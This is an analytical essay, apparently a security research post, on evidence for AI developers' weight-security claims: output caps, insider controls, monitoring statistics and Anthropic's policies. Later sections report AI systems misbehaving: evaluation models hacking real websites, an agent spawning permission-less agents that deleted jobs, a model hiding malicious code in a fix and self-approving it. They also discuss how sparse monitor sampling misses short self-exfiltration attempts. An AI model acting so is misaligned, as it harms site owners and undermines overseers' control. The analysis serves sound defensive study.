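| Total output never exceeds 400 KB an hour | The setting on the device that enforces the cap; a record of every change to it; a full count of outgoing data from a second meter | A team controlling all 50 accounts, and then the server itself, tries to exceed the cap | A single hour above 400 KB |
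| Researchers' code has no other way out | A register of every server and connection, compared with what is on the network; a log of storage devices | People and programs start inside and try to reach the outside by any other route | A connection that the meter doesn't count |
| A 7 GB copy would not be useful | A rule that the developer repeats the compression tests when methods improve | Specialists try to make a useful copy of M that small | A copy that meets the claim's definition of useful |
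| A thief doesn't already hold part of M | Complete output records from before the cap | Investigators search old output for pieces of the weights | Earlier output that, with another 7 GB, could make a useful copy |

The first test can last one day. If the testers use every account at once, no more than 9.6 MB should come out that day, and a cap that works the same way every hour should behave the same over two years. The testers should therefore concentrate on moments when the cap might work differently, such as a restart, a repair or a switch to a backup device. They should also have control of the server, because a cap that the server enforces on itself won't stop someone who has taken over the server.

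Finding every outbound channel is probably harder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends restricting and monitoring all of them. Some are easy to overlook, such as error messages and the logs the server sends to the security team. If three sites each hold a copy of M and each has its own cap of 400 KB an hour, a thief could take a different part from each and have 21 GB after two years. Thiergart and colleagues allow larger transfers between sites on encrypted storage devices. The cap doesn't cover these transfers, so the developer has to account for every device.

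The third row needs specialists in compression, because a penetration tester can show that 7 GB got out, but not whether 7 GB is a useful copy of M. The specialists need a repair budget close to the limit in the definition, and they need to work on M itself, because results from a model with 1.5 billion weights may not apply to a model hundreds of times larger. Their failure to make a useful copy that small would be weaker evidence than a measurement of the cap, since somebody may later invent a better method. RAND doubts that 1 per cent of a model's weights would be much use to a thief, but after compression a file 1 per cent of the original size could hold far more than 1 per cent of the weights.

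The last row matters because the old quotas may have been in force for some time. If they allowed 600 GB to leave during 2026, a cap starting in January 2027 can't recover any of it. The developer would have to show that the earlier output didn't contain the weights, which may be impossible if it kept only the totals.

Even with all this evidence, the subclaim covers only researchers' access. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt proposed limiting total uploads, hoping to protect servers that also handle customers' requests, even if an attacker had completely taken them over. But according to a reply in the comments, a lab's normal output to customers is reasonably likely to be similar in size to the weights of its most capable model. If so, a cap of 1 per cent a year would block nearly all of the lab's business. Better text compression could allow a tighter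 limit. Rinberg and colleagues reduced chat logs to about 9 per cent of their size, by their measure, without losing any text. A public API would still need a much higher cap than the researchers' servers, and a separate argument that the cap was low enough.

The cap also does little against distillation. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in the copying model. At 500 KB each, 10,000 transcripts would take up 5 GB, so a researcher could extract them all within two years without exceeding the cap.

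## Evidence that insider-threat controls protect the weights

A limit on the total data leaving a data centre works whether or not the researchers are honest. Most other defences against insiders rely on someone noticing that a trusted colleague is stealing.

Protecting the weights from insiders is hard for three reasons. First, an outsider has to do something unusual to reach the weights, but an administrator may handle them every week, so a theft can look like ordinary work. Second, insider thefts are rare, and a company may go years without one to learn from. Third, outside attackers can bribe, threaten or impersonate staff. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. That rating may be somewhat too pessimistic for weights, because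 the experts were discussing research secrets, which people can pass on in conversation, unlike a terabyte of data.

### Four kinds of insider

A lone opportunist steals for money, out of resentment, or because he thinks the model should be public. He knows the systems well but has no help. A recruited employee gets help from an outside organisation, which can supply tools and instructions and wait for the right moment. She may have been loyal until someone threatened her family, in which case earlier checks on her honesty would have found nothing.

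A planted candidate takes the job to steal. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He had passed a background check and four video interviews using a stolen American identity. The company caught him because his new laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it, whereas a more patient spy would have done the job well for a year first.

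With a compromised account, no employee is disloyal at all. An outsider has stolen somebody's credentials, and the logs show that person at work.

Many controls that developers list under insider threats mainly address outsiders who use an employee's stolen credentials. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes ten notable controls on its weights, including hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These four make a stolen password much less useful, but they do little against an employee who has the key and the approved laptop and works inside the approved network. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, also among the ten, apply to employees as well.

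### Fewer people, and two at a time

RAND's SL3 figures for the number of people with access are 100, 50 and 20, depending on the type of access. To see how much such limits could help, suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
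|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented and probably too high for carefully chosen staff. But the table shows why the two controls work well together. Cutting access from 100 people to 20 and requiring two thieves instead of one reduces the chance from 63 per cent to 2 per cent. The second column assumes that one willing person is enough, and the third assumes that a thief can't deceive an honest approver. Neither column covers a foreign agency that deliberately recruits two people.

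A document can list who is authorised to read the weights. An auditor should compare that list with everyone who could actually read them, including administrators who can grant themselves access and staff of the cloud company that hosts the servers. A tester can then log in as someone who isn't on the list and try to reach the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to read all its weights, so a long list needs explaining.

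Anthropic's 2025 report on its security measures describes a two-person approval system in which an employee authenticates with a physical key, gives a justification and gets a second person's authorisation. The permission then expires automatically. Logs can show that each step happened, but not whether the second person thought about the request.

Staff at Anthropic often have to approve commands that its AI coding agent wants to run. According to Anthropic, this review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost none of the commands that people review are malicious. Almost all requests for weights are honest too, so the people who approve them may also miss a malicious one. A developer could measure the problem by occasionally sending approvers requests with bad justifications and counting how many they refuse.

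The auditor also needs a list of exceptions to the controls, because a single exception is enough for a thief. When it announced these measures, Anthropic said it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most large companies could say the same.

### Screening, decoys and exits

RAND's SL3 measures include screening people every six months. Records can show that the developer screened everyone on time and what the checks covered. The developer can also test the screening by having someone apply for a job with a false employment history, with the knowledge of a few managers, and seeing whether anyone notices. But screening looks for reasons to distrust someone, such as unexplained money or a false identity, and a first-time thief may not have given any yet.

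Decoys are files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Anthropic (2026) said in non-binding plans from October 2024 that it would install decoys, including fake model weights, to detect intruders. Documentation can confirm that the decoys exist and trigger an alarm, but testing whether they fool anybody requires a red team that doesn't know where they are. Decoys will probably work best against an intruder who has taken over an account and has to search for the weights, since an engineer who regularly loads the real file won't open a fake one by mistake.

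For people who leave, the useful record is how long each person's last account stayed open after their departure. The auditor should start from the payroll, because the security team may have left the people whose accounts it forgot off its own list. A tester can try a former employee's password, access keys and laptop the day after they leave. An exit procedure also needs somebody to review what the person downloaded, because closing accounts doesn't recover a copy made a month earlier.

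### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring is the control that developers mention most readily, and "we monitor for insiders" is very hard to interpret without numbers.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, one of whom is a thief, and its software flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest people. The software will probably flag the thief, but it will also flag about 30 honest employees, so only about 3 per cent of its flags will be right.

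Somebody has to investigate all 31. If the software reassesses everyone each month, that could mean 360 false alarms a year, and an investigator who has just cleared 29 innocent colleagues may clear the next person too quickly. If investigators wrongly clear a third of the thieves they look at, the whole system catches 60 per cent of thieves, even though the software flags 90 per cent.

The software could flag only about one honest person in 3,300 for half of its flags to be right. Decoys come closer to this than most monitoring does. If a decoy catches 30 per cent of thieves and only one honest person in 10,000 ever opens it, about half of its alarms will be real.

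Watching fewer people gives investigators more time for each flag. If the developer monitors only the 20 people who can read the weights, and they are no more likely to be thieves than anyone else, still only 3 per cent of flags will be correct. But there will be only about one false alarm in every five rounds of checks, so investigators can spend weeks on each.

Anthropic has published figures for a similar system, which looks for harmful actions by its AI coding agents. In early 2026 an AI supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial attacks. The test didn't include the second model, so the 91 per cent doesn't measure how many attacks would have reached the researcher.

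A developer that monitors its staff would have even more trouble measuring sensitivity, because it has no real cases of weight theft on which to test the software. If it staged ten thefts and the software caught nine, the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. Real thieves might also behave differently from the people staging the thefts.

Coverage also matters. A rud.is summary of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared, and a thief who copied a file without deleting anything would have left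 less to notice. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it.

If the developer does know its system's sensitivity, a year without a discovery is some evidence that nobody is stealing the weights. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a thief is at work, and the whole system, including investigators, would catch 60 per cent of thieves within a year. A year without a discovery lowers the chance to about 0.4 per cent. Without the 60 per cent figure, the reader can't tell whether nothing was found because there was no theft or because the system would have missed it.

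### Staging a theft

The best way to obtain such a figure is to have someone attempt a theft. RAND's SL3 red team receives employee credentials, and a developer can go further by asking a trusted engineer to steal a dummy file using her own account and knowledge of the system. Only a few managers should know about the test.

The exercise measures whether anything physically stops the insider, whether anyone notices, and how long it takes to cut off her access. The report should list the time to notice her and the time to cut off her access separately, and an incident at Anthropic shows why. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, though they didn't get at the weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But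 The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks and that Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip. The site rud.is also describes the incident.

Ninety minutes is a good response time for chatbot misuse, but it is long enough to copy about 675 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Testers who stage a theft therefore have to compare how long the developer takes to close the account, starting from the first suspicious act, with how long it takes to remove a useful copy of the weights.

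Testers can also attack the monitoring itself. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. rud.is reports that Anthropic has fixed some of them. An equivalent test of the monitoring of human staff would use an engineer who knows which logs nobody reads.

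An employee who plays the thief in a security test has permission, so she isn't frightened and hasn't spent months deciding whether to steal. Her success or failure is good evidence about the company's systems, but not about how many of her colleagues would accept a bribe or whether a coworker would report her if she accepted one.

### Testing whether staff are honest

RAND's measures include integrity testing, which is meant to show whether employees would take a bribe. A tester might pose as a recruiter who offers money for a small piece of confidential information, or as a colleague who asks someone to skip an approval "just this once". Some police forces run similar tests on their own officers.

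The results would be less informative than they sound. If a developer makes a false offer to all 20 people who can read its weights and none of them accepts, the 95 per cent upper limit on the acceptance rate is still about 14 per cent. Cutting the number of people with access makes the weights safer but also leaves fewer people to test. A real recruiter would also spend months building a friendship and might offer a million dollars, while the tester makes one approach and has a budget. Staff who have heard about the programme may report the offer because they assume it is a test. (They may also report a real one for the same reason, which is perhaps the best argument for the programme.)

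Some tests would be unethical. A company can't threaten an employee's child to see how the employee reacts, so it has no acceptable way to measure resistance to coercion. It also shouldn't tempt someone in serious debt with a life-changing sum and then dismiss them for a crime they might never have considered otherwise.

The law sets further limits, which vary by country. US federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff. Data-protection and employment laws may restrict covert surveillance, and a developer that chose people to test by nationality could be breaking discrimination law. Employees who feel that the company is trying to trap them may also become less willing to report a colleague's strange behaviour or their own mistakes.

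A safer design would announce the programme in advance, test everyone who has the same level of access, use small temptations, and keep individual results from managers who decide on pay. It would mostly measure whether people follow simple rules and report problems, which is still useful because a spy may begin by asking for something small.

### Insiders who were caught

RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that colleagues had noticed warning signs in almost 40 per cent of cases. This is a reasonable argument for making it easy to report concerns. It also implies that colleagues noticed no warning signs in about 60 per cent of cases, whether or not there were any.

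The finding covers only people already known to be guilty, so it doesn't show how many innocent people behaved the same way. If colleagues would notice similar signs in 5 per cent of honest staff, a company of 3,000 with one thief would have about 150 innocent suspects and a 40 per cent chance that the thief was also a suspect. Fewer than one report in 300 would correctly identify the thief.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme studied many insider cases and found that people who steal intellectual property often do so within about a month of leaving. Reviewing a leaver's recent downloads is therefore sensible. However, companies look hardest at leavers' recent records, so they are more likely to discover thefts from that month than from three years earlier.

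In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the US indictment, Google had guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors, authenticated the devices on its network and used software to monitor data leaving it. Ding still copied text from internal files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year without Google noticing.

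Google detected some later uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his full history and found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It also discovered that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

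An audit could truthfully have listed almost every control described in the indictment. The monitoring software eventually raised an alarm, but the first investigation didn't uncover the main theft. No check of the door would have revealed that the badge records were false. However, Ding took documents. Stealing weights would have required moving far more data, which a limit on outgoing traffic might have stopped.

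Apple began investigating Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on its self-driving car project, after his supervisor thought he was being evasive when he resigned in 2018. Security staff then checked his network activity and camera footage, which showed him leaving a building with a box. In 2022, he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the FBI's complaint, about 2,700 "core employees" had access to the project's databases. That is far more than RAND's largest figure for access to weights.

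Both cases reached a court because the employer noticed something, so they can't show how often thefts go unnoticed. Insider programmes are hard to evaluate for the same reason. If reports of suspicious behaviour double after staff training, the staff may have become more alert, or more of them may be stealing. If discovered thefts fall to zero, the programme may have deterred the thieves or taught them how to avoid detection. Staging the same theft before and after the training would show more clearly whether detection had improved, but not whether the programme deters theft.

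### Which insiders Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's published policy shows how much a security claim can depend on its definition of an insider. The company calls its stronger set of protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. Until May 2025, the only insiders that the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

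Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from its security standard. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers. A footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The term therefore refers to access rather than skill, so a researcher with little hacking ability counts as sophisticated if she can request access.

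The standard therefore excludes the people who could steal the weights most easily. The footnote also doesn't specify whether an insider has to be an employee, so a reader can't tell whether the standard covers cloud company staff who can reach the servers.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog that now accompanies its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For biological and chemical weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they hardly changed the risk. For models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, its main worry was sabotage by the AI itself.

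The comparison with jailbreaks may well be right, but the argument about numbers is weaker. One employee who posted the weights online would give a model without safeguards to anyone with the computers to run it, and Anthropic could not recall the file, whereas it could patch a jailbreak.

By February 2026, Anthropic had changed its justification for leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope. In 2025 it had said that protection against them was unnecessary, which gave readers no reason to expect that it lacked that protection. Anthropic's Risk Report still excluded these insiders, but now said that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

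The third version of the policy appeared in the same month. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi welcomed it as requiring protection against insiders and recommending that the industry extend this to chief executives. The policy does make this recommendation, which in the July 2026 version says that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, even malicious insiders with the most access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. But Anthropic hasn't committed to it unconditionally, and the August 2026 Risk Report again put sophisticated insiders out of scope. According to rud.is, that report says no frontier developer yet meets the higher standard. It also redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them, so the public can't tell whether two-person approval is one of the six.

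Anthropic's controls may still stop some sophisticated insiders, but a standard that leaves them out claims less than RAND's SL3.

Anthropic does promise more monitoring. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Complete records would close gaps like the one around the agent that deleted the jobs. False alarms would still be a problem, and the evidence to ask for would be how many staged thefts the system caught, how many honest people it flagged, and what investigators did in each case.

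Insider-threat controls may be harder to enforce against the chief executive, because the second person in a two-person rule may be reluctant to refuse someone who can dismiss them. A developer could test this with little effort by having the chief executive ask for a copy of the weights without the required approval, while someone from outside the company records whether the staff refuse.

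## What developers have published and what it supports

Besides whether a claim covers insiders, most of what a reader needs to know about it comes from the answers to five questions. What exactly does the developer claim? Which attackers does the claim cover? What shows that the developer's controls work? What happened when skilled people attacked them? Who outside the company checked?

Anthropic has published the most information for readers to assess. When it disclosed a serious failure in its safeguards in August 2026, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Publishing more makes Anthropic easier to criticise than its competitors, but not less secure.

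### The 2025 standard

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required its ASL-3 models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" is a weak standard, because most people who attack a famous company are amateurs or opportunists.

Anthropic's list of attackers included activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders, and state programmes that use the same known techniques on many targets. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The included attackers roughly match RAND's OC1 and OC2, plus the criminal half of OC3.

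Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. This argument is about harm and is not evidence of whether they could take the weights.

The standard covered both kinds of evidence. Anthropic had to plan audits of its security, and it expected the plans to include a sampling-based audit of whether the controls operated effectively. Anthropic also expected regular, broad tests by independent red-teamers who were well known in the industry and had done well in competitions. This is a good specification, but it required only plans, and the findings were to go to Anthropic's own management.

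### More than 100 controls

Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. Its announcement mentioned more than 100 security controls, and its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of them. The report sorts attacks into six groups: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud systems, escalation from limited to greater access, and removal of the data.

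Anthropic's measures include two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, and binary allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on a company laptop. Anthropic makes the sensibly modest claim that allowlisting and its other laptop software block "less sophisticated malware". Every change to sensitive code needs a cryptographic signature, and some changes also need extra reviews.

A reader can conclude that Anthropic had considered a reasonable range of routes to the model weights and put some defence on each. The evidence that the defences worked is weaker. Anthropic held a SOC 2 Type II report, certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI systems), and CSA STAR Level 2, a cloud-security certification. All four involved outside audits. But a Type II report covers several past months, and Anthropic described the roughly 100 controls as new, so the report and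 certificates it already held can have covered few of them for long.

Outside auditors had also reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. This is useful evidence that someone competent examined the plans, but the review wasn't the audit the standard described, which would use sampling to test whether the controls operated effectively.

The most precise figure in the security half of the report is that 5.2 per cent of employees worked on security or closely related work, which is within the range of 5 to 10 per cent expected under the standard. This figure is easy to check, but a company could double its security staff and still miss a vulnerability that a thief could use.

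Anthropic wrote that red-team exercises simulating attacks had helped it find oversights, and that it would keep hiring "world-class" penetration testers. It didn't report the number of tests, where the testers started, what they spent or how far they got. Without the results or any idea of how likely the tests were to expose a weakness, a reader has no reason to change their estimate of a thief's chance of success.

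Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so its security claim depends partly on other companies. The report lists what Anthropic requires of these partners, including audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders, but a reader would need the partners' own audit reports to learn what controls they have in place.

### Results for jailbreaks but not for theft

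Anthropic is much more forthcoming about attacks on its chatbot's safeguards. In October 2026, it compared an automated red-teaming system with the people who had entered its bug bounties. Both tried to get past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 contests and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

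Those few sentences cover what the testers attacked, how often, with what result and how long it took. The work concerns only jailbreaks, but Anthropic had listed it in its roadmap under the title "World-class internal red-teaming", and someone skimming the page could easily mistake it for evidence about weight security.

The difference is reasonable, because jailbreak testers attack a product that anyone can buy, while a report on a mock theft describes systems that outsiders have never seen. But Anthropic could publish the equivalent numbers without describing those systems. A statement such as "Four testers with an employee's account worked for ten weeks and reached two of five flags" would help a thief very little.

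### From required controls to required arguments

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. In that version, Anthropic explains that specific lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. It now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument should cover.

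Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It expects these protections to satisfy its recommendation for the industry, but says it can't guarantee they will against attackers who keep adapting.

This is an improvement in one way, because a strong argument that theft won't lead to catastrophe addresses the outcome, as a safety case should. But the new version has no equivalent of the 2025 clause about sampling audits and expert red-teamers. It requires Anthropic to discuss how effective its protections are but doesn't specify what evidence the discussion must include. An outside firm will review the company's compliance about once a year, but will cover procedures, not results.

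Promises that change this often are also hard to rely on. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) takes such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally", expecting Anthropic to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is clearly dangerous but technically below it. Anyone who cites Anthropic's security standard should therefore give the version and date.

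In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of important security improvements by 1 July 2027. It says in the same paragraph that security depends on the weakest link, so Anthropic could meet this goal and still leave a serious weakness among the unfinished items. The list isn't public, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has.

Another project tests what work would be like under extreme security. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them, and planned to soon isolate some of the systems that serve its models. It had mostly measured how much isolation reduced productivity and had given less attention to comparable physical security. The prototypes are therefore evidence that staff could work this way, which was one of the main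 doubts, but not that the isolation would stop an attacker.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights, which could make it harder for a thief to disguise stolen data as ordinary answers. While building it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic (the stream of text fragments that models read and write), and this has revealed one rare, harmless glitch. That shows the system can detect a fault, but a planted attempt to smuggle out weights would test whether it can detect theft.

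### What the 2026 Risk Reports add

In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims to have a programme "to protect ASL-3 model weights against most non-state attackers". The report describes each of ten controls in a sentence or two, mostly by its purpose. For example, limits on outgoing data are meant to make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The report doesn't give the limit, so a reader can't work out how long the theft would take.

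Whether Anthropic should publish the limit depends on how it works. If the limit is a fixed cap, a thief who knows the number still can't exceed it. If it is an alarm threshold, a thief who knows the number can steal the weights slowly enough to avoid triggering the alarm.

The 186-page August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on misaligned AI with eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, much like the top level of a claims-arguments-evidence case. This structure lets a reviewer look for the weak step in the argument. An appendix on weight security lists ten controls, but readers have to supply the argument about theft themselves.

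The appendix does contain reasons to expect that theft will become harder to prevent. According to rud.is, Anthropic names three:

- It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies.
- Models improve faster than defences do, so attackers become more capable.
- Each barrier against misuse or distillation makes a stolen copy more attractive, because theft becomes the cheaper way to get a model without safeguards.

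If these claims are right, evidence about weight security loses value faster than its date suggests. A test in February 2026 involved a smaller target and weaker, less motivated attackers than one in December.

In an April update on the risks of Mythos Preview, published between the two reports, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider them a significant danger with that model, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". This admission is stronger evidence than most of the reassuring statements, because a company has little reason to make it unless it is true.

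### The model as the thief

A model could also steal its own weights by copying them to an outside computer. Anthropic's case against this risk relies largely on monitoring. The commentator thezvi summarizes the argument as a claim that Anthropic would catch the model in the attempt and a claim that it would limit the damage if the model succeeded. thezvi isn't convinced by either claim and doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop such an escape in future.

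Anthropic publishes figures on this monitoring. One of the monitors covers all traffic from its common coding tools, which is the most closely watched. According to rud.is, the sampling rate is 0.2 per cent for some other internal traffic in which models use tools, and the incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened in that traffic.

Anthropic published its sampling rate, which readers need to calculate how likely the monitor is to receive a harmful request. A single harmful request has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If each request is sampled independently, the monitor has a 63 per cent chance of receiving at least one request from a campaign of 500. It must then recognise that request as harmful. The sampling is therefore moderately good evidence of security against long campaigns, but almost no evidence of security against a theft that takes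 a few steps.

### What Anthropic withholds

The policy gives four reasons for redactions: legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. The weaknesses in the monitoring appear only in the full report, for a newer reason. According to rud.is, Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data, because a model could learn from them how to avoid the monitor.

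In February, the list of ten controls had one marked redaction, on two-person approval. By August, six of the ten had redacted caveats. The public can't tell whether the controls had got worse or Anthropic had looked harder and written more candidly for the people who see the full version. It would help if Anthropic at least sorted the caveats into "doesn't cover every system", "has exceptions" and "not yet finished", which would give a thief little useful information.

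One reviewer, Anthropic's own model Mythos 5, had access to internal messages, documents and code that the public could not see. Anthropic asked it whether a draft of the misalignment section was misleading or too heavily redacted. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section was candid overall but that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports", according to The Next Web. It also wrote that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that could have been described more abstractly. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

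This is better than no review, but the reviewer is the company's own product and the subject of the assessment. The August report had no outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, could have asked for one but hadn't, and thezvi thought it should next time. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions.

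### Eleven months without the filters

The August report also disclosed a large gap in Anthropic's control over access to its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Contracting firms had vetted these people, but many of the firms couldn't have screened out even the less capable type of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

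The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so anyone who checked the logs for signs of trouble would have found none.

Nobody took any weights, so the gap doesn't refute the claim about theft, but it does bear on how Anthropic knew its controls were in place. In a row about partners' systems, the May 2025 report promised "Real-time classifier guards consistent across environments". That month, the contractors' platforms were running without the classifiers. An auditor who tested the classifiers on the public product would have found them working. The February 2026 Risk Report also missed the gap because Anthropic, as it later wrote, hadn't considered these platforms "as a risk surface".

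The weights could have the same problem. Even if two-person approval works on every storage system in the register, one forgotten system could have a setting that turns off both the approval and the log. Anthropic concluded more broadly that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic used a model to review every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

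The sample of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems. By the formula for clean samples, up to about 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, nearly a tenth, could still contain real misuse. A careful attacker's conversations would also have been among those transcripts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in a footnote that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its contracting firms, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff could have read all 378 transcripts in a few days. Anthropic argues more persuasively that most of the conversations were short, and that help with a weapon would take many long ones.

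The contractors who improperly obtained a key to Mythos Preview (see the section on insiders) were working on the same platforms, and that model also ran without the biological classifiers. They gained unauthorised access to the model but did not steal its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the key.

### Other incidents

Documents about Anthropic's Mythos model leaked in March 2026, before its release. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reports that they described Mythos as the company's most capable model yet. A few documents are far easier to copy than terabytes of weights, so the leak is little evidence that a thief could have reached the model. But it does illustrate that a developer's protections may cover the weights without covering much of what people write about the model.

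A failure in Anthropic's own tests is more relevant. According to thezvi, models under evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it searched its old records. It did so because, by the same account, a series of failures at OpenAI had led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that its limits on outgoing data forced it to understand how data leaves its internal systems. The evaluations may have run somewhere those limits didn't apply, so the statement could still be true. But an unnoticed open connection would defeat a cap on data leaving the servers that hold the weights. A reviewer now has good reason to ask Anthropic how it knows it has found every connection.

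In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets. rud.is reports that in the most serious case, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source program and used a second account to approve its own change.

An assessor should try the same trick against a two-person rule for copying weights. Two years earlier, one might reasonably have assumed that only a patient human attacker would think of the trick.

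None of these incidents is a known theft of weights.

### Google and the outside ratings

The RAND levels in Google's framework are more precise than Anthropic's "most attackers" because they refer to defined classes of attacker. But a recommended level is a target, so "SL3" beside a type of model doesn't show that Google has reached SL3 or has the measures on RAND's list.

Outside ratings don't settle which developers are secure, because each rests on narrow evidence. The 2025 assessment of 12 developers' safety frameworks scored what the companies had written. A company that ignored a good policy would therefore outscore one with excellent security and a vague policy.

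Thiergart estimated the same year that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. This estimate is about the labs' actual security, but it is one specialist's impression and doesn't rate the labs individually.

In the most recent judgement, reported by rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop both sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. If that is right, no frontier developer can justifiably claim SL4. The judgement does not settle whether some developer could stop the insiders alone, as SL3 requires. Anthropic knows its own defences far better than its rivals', so its judgement about itself deserves more weight than its judgement about other developers.

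The labs are still some way from being able to resist attacks by leading states, according to all of these ratings. The ratings are too rough to rank one developer above another, and none of them includes a report of an attempted theft.

| Developer and date | Claim | Control evidence | Test evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Highly protected against most attackers, excluding states that target it and insiders with access to the weights | More than 100 controls, some described; four certificates or audit reports | Mentions of red-team exercises and penetration tests, without results | Auditors for the certificates and for the initial design of the controls |
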